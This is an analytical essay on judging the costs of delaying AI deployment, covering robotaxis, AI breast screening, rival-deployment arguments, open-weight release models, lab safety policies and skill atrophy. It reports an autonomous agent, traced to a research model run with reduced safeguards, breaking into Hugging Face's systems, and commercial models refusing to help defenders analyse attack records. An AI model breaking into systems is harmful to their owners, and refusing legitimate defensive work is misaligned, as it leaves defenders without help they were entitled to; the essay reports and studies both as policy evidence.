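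The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster when more people use them. If they could improve rapidly without widespread use, developers could make them safer during the delay, and regulators could approve them sooner and in better condition. Kalra and Groves recognised that this could make the two policies roughly equal, but considered such rapid improvement implausible.

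They also warned that the numbers did not account for public reaction. People tend to expect driverless cars to be "flawless", as the head of GHSA, an association of state road-safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. Kalra said that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and that the right moment to introduce the cars was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had raised the same worry a year earlier.

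The published figures give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be to make early release the worse choice. If the backlash ended driverless cars for good before they had saved anyone, its probability would have to exceed about 47 per cent (520,000 divided by 1.1 million). If the cars instead came back in 2040, early release would lose little or nothing. The backlash argument therefore holds only if the backlash is both likely and lasting.

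RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo. RAND says that neither the spouse nor those companies influenced the report, which was peer reviewed. Waymo now cites the study to explain why society should not wait for perfect technology. These connections are a reason to check the assumptions that favour early release, though they do not refute the model.

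Events since 2017 have followed neither scenario. Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020, but Waymo opened a public robotaxi service in Phoenix that year and then expanded city by city. Its cars reached an injury-crash rate about 80 per cent below that of human drivers after covering less than 0.01 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. That counts against the assumption that large improvements require widespread use, at least on mapped city streets. Learning to drive in snow or on rural roads may still take a great many miles in those conditions.

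A backlash came, but it hit only one company. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo kept growing.

### Simulated patients and real ones

Medicine has no equivalent of Waymo's mileage, so claims about forgone benefit often rest on tests. In October 2026, Microsoft described a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering medical tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency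 cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

Putting these scores into the formula would probably overstate the benefits forgone. For an emergency department with 10,000 patients a year, the system would appear to add 3,300 correct diagnoses, but this assumes that every patient is a diagnostic puzzle, and many arrive with an obvious fracture or cut. Generalists can also consult specialists about difficult patients, so the physicians' score is not the hospital's real baseline. A wrong first diagnosis may do no harm if someone corrects it in time. The study provides good evidence that the system can reason through a case when the information is available, but it did not measure harm to patients. The system's advantage also shrank from 47 percentage points to 33 when the cases became more typical, and it might shrink further in an ordinary clinic.

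MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is much closer to what the formula needs. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI-supported group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI support.

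Some cancers found by screening would never have caused illness, so finding more of them doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings after a scan seemed clear. The rates, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is 21 fewer per 100,000 women, with a confidence interval from about 62 fewer to 32 more. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was better than standard screening or acceptably close to it, and found that it was. It is still uncertain whether AI support prevents interval cancers.

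A health service that delays this system can reasonably count the radiologist time the system would have saved as a lost benefit. It can use 21 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women as a central estimate, provided it shows the range. The evidence covers only software that supports radiologists, so an agent that cleared scans with no human reader would need its own trial.

### The hours-saved calculation

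Vendors often express the cost of inaction in money, by multiplying the hours saved per worker by the number of workers and their hourly wage. For example, a vendor tells the hospital that its agent will save each of 40 pharmacists six hours a week. At $60 an hour for 50 weeks, that comes to $720,000 a year, so the vendor says that "every month of delay costs $60,000".

Users usually estimate the six hours, and they may leave out the time spent checking the agent's work. If a timed comparison shows four hours saved and one hour of extra checking, the figure halves to $360,000. The hospital still pays the same salaries, so it saves that money only if it cuts overtime, leaves a post unfilled or avoids hiring someone.

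Otherwise the value of the time depends on what the pharmacists do with it, and other parts of the work may limit that. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found such a limit in software development, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, then review and test it. A vendor who valued the extra code at the programmers' hourly rate would have overstated the gain in releases about sixfold. The ratio won't be the same in a pharmacy, but the hospital can look for the same effect by counting completed renewals or patients seen.

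Wages also don't measure how many patients a delay would harm, which is what the hospital wants to know. If freed pharmacists would catch errors on the wards, the hospital should estimate those errors directly and leave out the wages for the same hours to avoid counting the benefit twice.

### Discounting a claim by the quality of its evidence

Claimed benefits tend to shrink when better evidence arrives, partly because vendors publicise their most flattering results. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking an estimate towards what is typical of similar products. If the typical benefit is close to zero, the corrected estimate is the claimed benefit multiplied by V / (V + N), where V is the variance of true benefits among similar products and N is the variance of the error in this kind of evidence.

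Suppose the true benefits of prescription agents typically differ by about 10 patients a year, and the result of a test on past cases typically differs from the live result by about 15. The share of a claimed benefit to count is then 10² / (10² + 15²), or 31 per cent, so a claim of 25 patients spared counts as about 8.

Few organisations know these variances, so the scale below offers starting points. The percentages are judgments, and an organisation with a record of past claims and results should replace them with its own.

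| Evidence for the benefit | Share of the claim to count |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial in ordinary use that measures the harm itself, as in MASAI | 90% |
| Independent comparison of real-world records, as by IIHS | 75% |
| Developer's analysis of real use, with data others can check, as by Waymo | 60% |
| Test on simulated or past cases, as by Microsoft | 30% |
| Users' estimates of time saved | 10% or less |
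| Projection with no data from the agent | 0% |

A claim drops at least one row if its evidence comes from a different setting or an older version of the agent. Evidence about another company's product belongs in the last row unless someone has shown that the two products perform alike. The discount applies to the central estimate, so an organisation that has already used the cautious end of a confidence interval should not also apply the full discount.

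The hospital can raise its agent's percentage on the scale by collecting better evidence, for instance by running the agent on live requests without letting it send any orders. If the hospital never does this, the percentage stays low partly because of its own inaction. The scale should also apply to countable harms from deploying the agent. If a critic uses the same test on past cases to predict 20 injuries a year, the hospital should count about 6.

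## Judging whether less careful actors would fill the gap

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's prescription agent discovers that the agent often misjudges doses for patients with kidney disease. Until the company fixes the fault, the agent would do more harm than the staff it replaces. The safety team wants to hold it back for a year. The sales director objects that a competitor with weaker testing is about to sell a similar agent to the same hospitals, so waiting will leave patients worse off.

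The sales director's argument has four steps:

1. Someone else will deploy a similar agent.
2. Their agent will do more harm than ours.
3. Deploying ours will reduce the use of theirs, or the harm it does.
4. Refusing to deploy ours therefore makes things worse.

This argument is unnecessary for an agent that does more good than harm on its own. People use it for agents that fail the ordinary comparison with the baseline, so each of the first three steps needs its own evidence. Evidence for the third step is most often missing.

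### Why the third step matters

Suppose the faulty agent would harm 20 more patients a year than present practice does, and the competitor's agent would harm 100 more. It is tempting to compare 20 with 100 and choose the smaller number. But if both companies find customers, the total is 120. Deploying the faulty agent reduces harm only if it prevents more than 20 of the competitor's 100 injuries:

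**Chance that the rival deploys × share of its harm prevented × rival's harm > harm added by deploying**

| Chance that the rival deploys | Share of its harm prevented | Injuries prevented | Injuries added | Effect of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50 | 20 | 30 fewer |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 20 | 10 more |
| 60% | 50% | 30 | 20 | 10 fewer |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 20 | 14 more |

To break even, the faulty agent has to prevent a fifth of the rival's harm if the rival is certain to deploy, or a third if the chance is 60 per cent.

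Evidence for the first step is often easy to find. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on models with open weights, which anyone can download. In July 2026, the leading ones performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. But not everyone who can download a model can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, which few small organisations have.

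The second step requires running the same safety test on both agents. Without a shared test, a company tends to compare its own intentions with its rival's record. A reputation for safety work also doesn't guarantee that a company's agents are safe. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigation traced the break-in mainly to one of OpenAI's own research models, which it had been using in internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

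A careful developer's deployment could reduce a rival's harm by winning customers who would otherwise have bought the rival's agent, giving defenders a tool against attackers, or setting an example that the rival follows. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, relies mainly on example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says companies soon take more interest in a practice after recruits who turned them down tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

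GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* offers some outside support for this, noting that 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks like the one Anthropic published first. This shows that the frameworks spread, but not how much harm they prevented. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a release prompts rivals to hurry, it could increase the harm they cause instead of preventing some of it.

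Whether this argument applies also depends on who is making it. A hospital can rarely use it, because other hospitals' careless agents don't treat its patients. Its own staff's use of unapproved chatbots can affect them, so that belongs in the baseline. A regulator can use the argument if refusing to approve an agent would send patients to an online pharmacy abroad with a worse one, but it then needs to know how many patients would go.

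### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a deployment adds to what would exist anyway, given the available substitutes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), arguing that anyone who claims such a model is dangerous should compare it with closed models and older tools such as web search. Their method is to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of the risk the model adds, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions.

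For example, a chatbot that gives a forger a convincing template for a prescription request adds little risk if the same template is already on many websites. The marginal risk may be large if an agent can send 10,000 forged requests overnight and adapt each one to the pharmacy's replies, because the websites can't do that.

The method is fair to both sides, but it can mislead when many actors use it separately. Suppose ten companies sell agents that forgers can use, and any nine could supply every forger. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its agent alone would change nothing, yet the ten together account for the whole problem. A low marginal risk therefore means that one company's refusal would achieve little, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

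### A model of who gains from release

Commey expresses part of the idea mathematically. A laboratory has a dual-use model, one that helps both attackers and defenders. If the laboratory withholds it, others will eventually get a substitute by building one, stealing one or waiting for a competitor's release. Withholding therefore delays people, and its effect depends on whom it delays most.

Commey assumes that each group's chance of getting a substitute stays constant over time, at a yearly rate λ. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release gives everyone access at once, so the expected access it adds at time t is also e^(−λt), where one unit means moving from certainly having no access to certainly having it.

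His illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders. He assumes a rate close to zero for opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and use whatever is freely available.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year anyway | Expected access that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
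| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Close to 0% | Nearly 1 |

Withholding the model delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, so release adds more access for defenders. The argument for release fails if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. Release then adds 0.82 units of access for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders, who would mostly have found a substitute anyway.

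The figures also assume that the model is equally useful to everyone. Commey's own baseline makes it slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95). This changes the gains to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, which removes most of the defenders' advantage.

Comparing the gains in access also requires estimating how much harm each group would prevent or cause with a unit of access. Suppose a unit prevents 100 injuries in defenders' hands and causes 80 in sophisticated adversaries' hands. Release then prevents 50 injuries and causes 31. If opportunistic attackers cause 10 more, release still prevents 9 more injuries than it causes. If they cause 25 more, it causes 6 more than it prevents. The argument that serious criminals will get the technology anyway is correct in both cases, but the decision depends on how much harm the opportunistic attackers cause.

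Commey compares four policies over the long run. A laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before public release, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with minimal restrictions. He considers broader benefits, such as privacy and competition, and the drawback that a laboratory can't recall a model once people have copied it.

Under his baseline assumptions, the head start narrowly beats release with safeguards. But across the 2,048 combinations of assumptions he tests, release with safeguards is best in 43.6 per cent, the head start in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restriction in 6.8 per cent.

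Which policy wins depends heavily on ranges that Commey chose himself, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access wins in 7.7 per cent of cases when the ranges are narrow and 32.3 per cent when they are wide. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders take to get a usable substitute.

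The pattern in the results is more useful than the totals. As the adversaries' rate rises from the slowest quarter of its range to the fastest, controlled access's share of wins falls from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. As opportunistic misuse rises from its lowest quarter to its highest, that share rises from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent. How much opportunistic misuse to expect may therefore be a more important question than whether determined rivals will soon catch up.

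Restrictions can also hinder defenders who already have access. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Commey cautions that the case doesn't show that public release of the attacking model would have prevented anything. But it is direct evidence that a safeguard meant to stop attackers can slow a defender during an emergency.

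### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic tried a head start when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Such a programme works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

**μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

where μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. He assumes a defenders' rate of 2.5, so that they need 4.8 months on average. With adversaries at 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a two-month head start 32 per cent. But if defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, the chance over a full year is only 11 per cent, and extending the head start barely helps.

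The actual length of the head start in this case is hard to determine. On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so attackers did not necessarily gain all the capabilities that the selected organisations had. Later that month, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Mythos was back online on a limited basis after Anthropic worked with the US government, and that Fable 5 might soon follow.

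In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos showed a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on whether Mythos had brought a practical gain in finding flaws. If rivals kept to the trend, defenders had until roughly November before other models could match Mythos at exploiting flaws, but they may have had no lead in finding them.

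The PHP emergency fits that reading, since the security firm Calif found the first flaw with only a generally available model. That flaw was still open four months into Project Glasswing, so the protection given to selected organisations had not reached all the software that others depend on. The fix was also installed slowly, which matters because the defenders' rate is supposed to measure installation.

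Epoch's review was about the model's abilities. To show whether Project Glasswing prevented harm, Anthropic or its partners would have to report which flaws they fixed, how many users installed the fixes, and how soon attackers could have found the same flaws. Similar evidence is missing for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities that the White House announced in July 2026. According to Commey, the White House said in the announcement that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports, but gave no figures for repair times or harm prevented.

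### What developers' policies say about rivals

Developers have written the argument into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches them. The framework has a section headed "Marginal risk" for the case where another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, on three conditions:

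- The company must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

The third condition limits how far the rule can lower standards. Suppose developers A, B and C have safeguards that score 90, 60 and 30 on some scale. If C releases a dangerous system, A and B can both relax their safeguards, but each has to stay above C, the least careful developer. Neither can go below 31, so they can't keep undercutting each other. However, one careless newcomer could still lead two much larger companies to weaken their safeguards, unless the first condition prevented it.

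This text dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic has gone further in making its commitments depend on rivals. According to GovAI, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

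Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

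In the same passage, the company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So the company based the change on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's clause requires confirmation that a rival has acted.

Anthropic's policy includes commitments to delay, but each depends on evidence about competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing. OpenAI, by contrast, needs proof about a rival before it can relax its safeguards.

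The policy defines a highly capable model as one that could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost or that greatly speeds up AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told US securities regulators it had met the threshold, judging by what it expects from future models. The company concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The outside evaluator METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). With several laboratories close together, though, Anthropic would find it hard to get clear evidence that nobody else was near.

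If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from others, its policy requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how much that comparison mattered. When this argument plays a major role, the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the assessment. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. It can also pause in other circumstances.

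### Objections and replies

One objection is that every competitor can argue at once that others would release anyway. Suppose five developers would each prefer to hold an agent back, but each expects the other four to release. All five then release, and each prediction comes true only because the others made the same one. In its policy, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but the companies that pose those risks can avoid them.

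Defenders of the argument can reply that each developer may still be right about its own choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. The remedy is then an agreement, such as those proposed for a shared slowdown, and a single company that holds back alone may achieve nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described the prevailing view as "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

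In August, OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both pauses were partial, and they don't show that companies can hold back without losing much, but they do show that competitive pressure leaves some room for choice. They also complicate the second step of the argument, since OpenAI looked more cautious in August but Anthropic was the one to announce a pause in November.

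A second objection comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody and is likely to be wrong.

Suppose five developers independently assess an agent that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If only one developer could release it, that would also be the chance of a mistaken release. With five, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. To bring the risk back to 20 per cent, each would have to be strict enough to make the mistake only 4.4 per cent of the time. If they instead decided by majority vote, each with the original 20 per cent error rate, the chance of approving the agent would be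 about 6 per cent.

A developer tempted to go first should therefore ask why others with similar agents have not. They may have found a danger it missed. But they may instead lack money or customers, and the five assessments are rarely independent. If all of them rely on the same test, they will tend to be wrong together, and adding developers raises the risk by less than it would if the assessments were independent.

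The curse can also lead to mistaken refusals. Suppose the agent is beneficial, but a hospital needs approval from five committees to deploy it, each with a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 67 per cent. Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that people in such positions pool their evidence or defer to the group's judgment. That advice would restrain a committee from blocking the agent on its own judgment, as well as a developer from deploying it that way.

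The third objection is that the people who make the argument tend to profit from its conclusion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors in a company valued that highly expect it to sell its models. The day before the offering, critics published a statement highlighting the company's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people eventually signed. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also warned of "race conditions" that encourage reckless decisions.

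A profit motive doesn't make an argument false, and it can also favour restriction. Commey points out that a laboratory which controls access protects its subscription income and its hold over users, whether or not this makes anyone safer. It might then withhold more than society would want. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The practical answer to a conflict of interest is to have someone outside the company check the estimate, because approval by the company's own board is only a partial safeguard.

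### Evidence that would make the argument credible

The maker of the faulty prescription agent could support its case with evidence of this kind:

- **A named rival and a date.** The company should identify who would deploy, to which customers, and when. Records of how long substitutes took to appear after earlier delays are better than a general claim that competition is fierce.
- **Signs that the rival would go ahead regardless.** Signed contracts or a finished product count for more than a prediction that the rival will respond to the company's own release.
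- **The same test of both agents.** An independent tester should run the kidney cases, among others, on each of them.
- **A measure of displacement.** The company can look at past launches, price changes and outages. If hospitals that lost access to its product for a month mostly bought the competitor's, then its presence does displace the rival. If they went back to pharmacists, it doesn't.
- **A count of new users.** Some customers would use no agent at all if the company held back. The harm from deploying to them belongs on the other side of the account.
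- **Proof that protection reaches people.** A company that claims a head start for defenders should report how many have installed the fixes and how quickly. The number of partners is not enough.

The company should also look for a less harmful way to reduce the injuries its competitor causes. It could publish its kidney cases so that hospitals can test any agent they are offered, and warn the regulator about the fault. If that prevented even 10 of the competitor's 100 injuries, it would do more good than deploying the faulty agent and winning over a tenth of the competitor's customers, because the company's own agent would not cause another 20 injuries.

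Once there is evidence, the company should discount the estimate according to the quality of that evidence, as it would for any other claimed benefit. Suppose past outages show that half of its customers would otherwise buy the competitor's agent, and an independent test supports the figure of 100 injuries if all of them did. If the rival is certain to deploy, the expected number of prevented injuries is 50. Giving the evidence a weight of 60 per cent reduces that to 30, which the company can count against the 20 injuries its own agent adds. If it has only the sales director's forecast, the weight is zero and nothing offsets the 20 injuries.

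## Counting skills lost through use and skills never formed without it

The hospital's staff let 60 harmful prescriptions through each year, but that figure is for pharmacists who renew prescriptions every day. If an agent does the work for two years and then breaks down, they may do worse, and colleagues who joined in the meantime may never have learned the task. However, a hospital that refuses the agent may never learn how to test, supervise or repair one.

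People call all of this "skills atrophy", so both sides of the argument can use the phrase. Skills that staff lose or never acquire because of the agent are harms of deployment. A lack of skill in supervising agents is a harm of not deploying them, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Experienced staff who stop practising

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors did in the three months before the software was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after.

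*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 per cent in 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent in 648. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had considerable skill to lose.

The study was observational, so other things may have changed between the two periods. It didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found. Zhou also points out that the later patients who went without the software may not have been chosen at random. The two groups of patients differed too, but the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference makes the fall harder to explain away.

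*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that two other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. The objection is only half convincing, because one of those measures, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06.

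A later Norwegian trial found no significant loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the software was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 per cent. Neither change was significant. However, the trial can't rule out a fall of about 5 points among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish loss.

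The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the tool. The Polish result is therefore a better guide to a one-day outage, when staff are still used to relying on the agent, while the Norwegian result is more relevant to a permanent withdrawal.

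The Norwegian averages also hide changes in both directions. After the software was removed, five of the 13 doctors found polyps more often than they had before using it, six found them less often and two found them about as often. Some of the doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase, so much of this variation could be chance.

Even if the Polish figures are right, the software could be worth having. A review of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found adenoma detection rates of 44.7 per cent with such software and 36.7 per cent without it. If the software raises the rate by 8 points when it is on, and having used it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, doctors find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they use it in more than 43 per cent of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues note that the doctors working without software in those trials may already have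 lost some skill by using it. The gain would then be smaller, and doctors would have to use the software in a larger share of examinations to raise detection overall.

### Newcomers who never learn the task

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

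The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 and 67 per cent, a slightly wider gap.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. The difference in scores was largest on debugging questions, which is worrying because people who supervise an AI system need to be able to work out why its output is wrong.

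How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. Four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent and took only two and a half minutes longer on the tasks. But participants chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted.

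Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with agents, because people can delegate to them with less thought. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. In the study, 54 computing students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better than the others, despite starting from better code.

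That study had no group working without AI, so it shows only that one kind of help teaches less than another. Novices using the agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so managers could no longer tell from finished work who had the skill.

The effect also appears outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems, just over half of them with an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. Those who had been using it did worse than the others on the next three problems and were quicker to give up.

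Learners do better with tools that make them do the work themselves. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes surgical trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instrument would take. In a final test without guidance, they outperformed a control group on six measures. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in school mathematics. Unrestricted AI help left pupils worse at solving problems alone, but a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. With the prescription agent, by contrast, a new pharmacist learns almost nothing from orders that go out unread.

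### Organisations that never learn to supervise

The argument against refusing to deploy agents is that people learn to supervise them by working with them. Mussington asserts this in SC Media but offers no data, and there is little direct evidence for it. A convincing study would compare organisations that adopted an agent early with similar ones that waited, and count how many of the agent's errors each caught. There seems to be no such study.

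The nearest evidence is discouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes research in which people repeatedly used AI to check whether claims were true. Their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve across sessions, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined over the weeks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

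Knowledge of the task may matter more than experience with AI. In the web-game study, students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood the agent's code better. If the same is true of pharmacists, a hospital where they stop practising renewals will supervise the agent less well, however long it has used one.

Some knowledge comes only from use. A hospital can't learn from a manual how an agent handles the hospital's badly scanned forms, or whom to call when the queue freezes at night. But a late adopter may be able to learn much of this within months or hire someone who already knows it, and an update to the agent can make this knowledge outdated. The claim that waiting causes a lasting loss of expertise therefore needs much better support than it has now.

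### What aviation has learned about manual flying

Airlines have long managed this problem. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had retained their hand-eye skills well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and tracking the aircraft's position, had deteriorated.

Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, although only two of them ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble navigating without the computer and recognising instrument failures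 that the researchers introduced after secretly disabling the warnings.

When asked what they were thinking about, the pilots also reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with full automation, compared with 7 per cent when flying entirely by hand. Casner and colleagues concluded that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. This matters for the hospital because reviewing prescriptions is almost entirely cognitive work.

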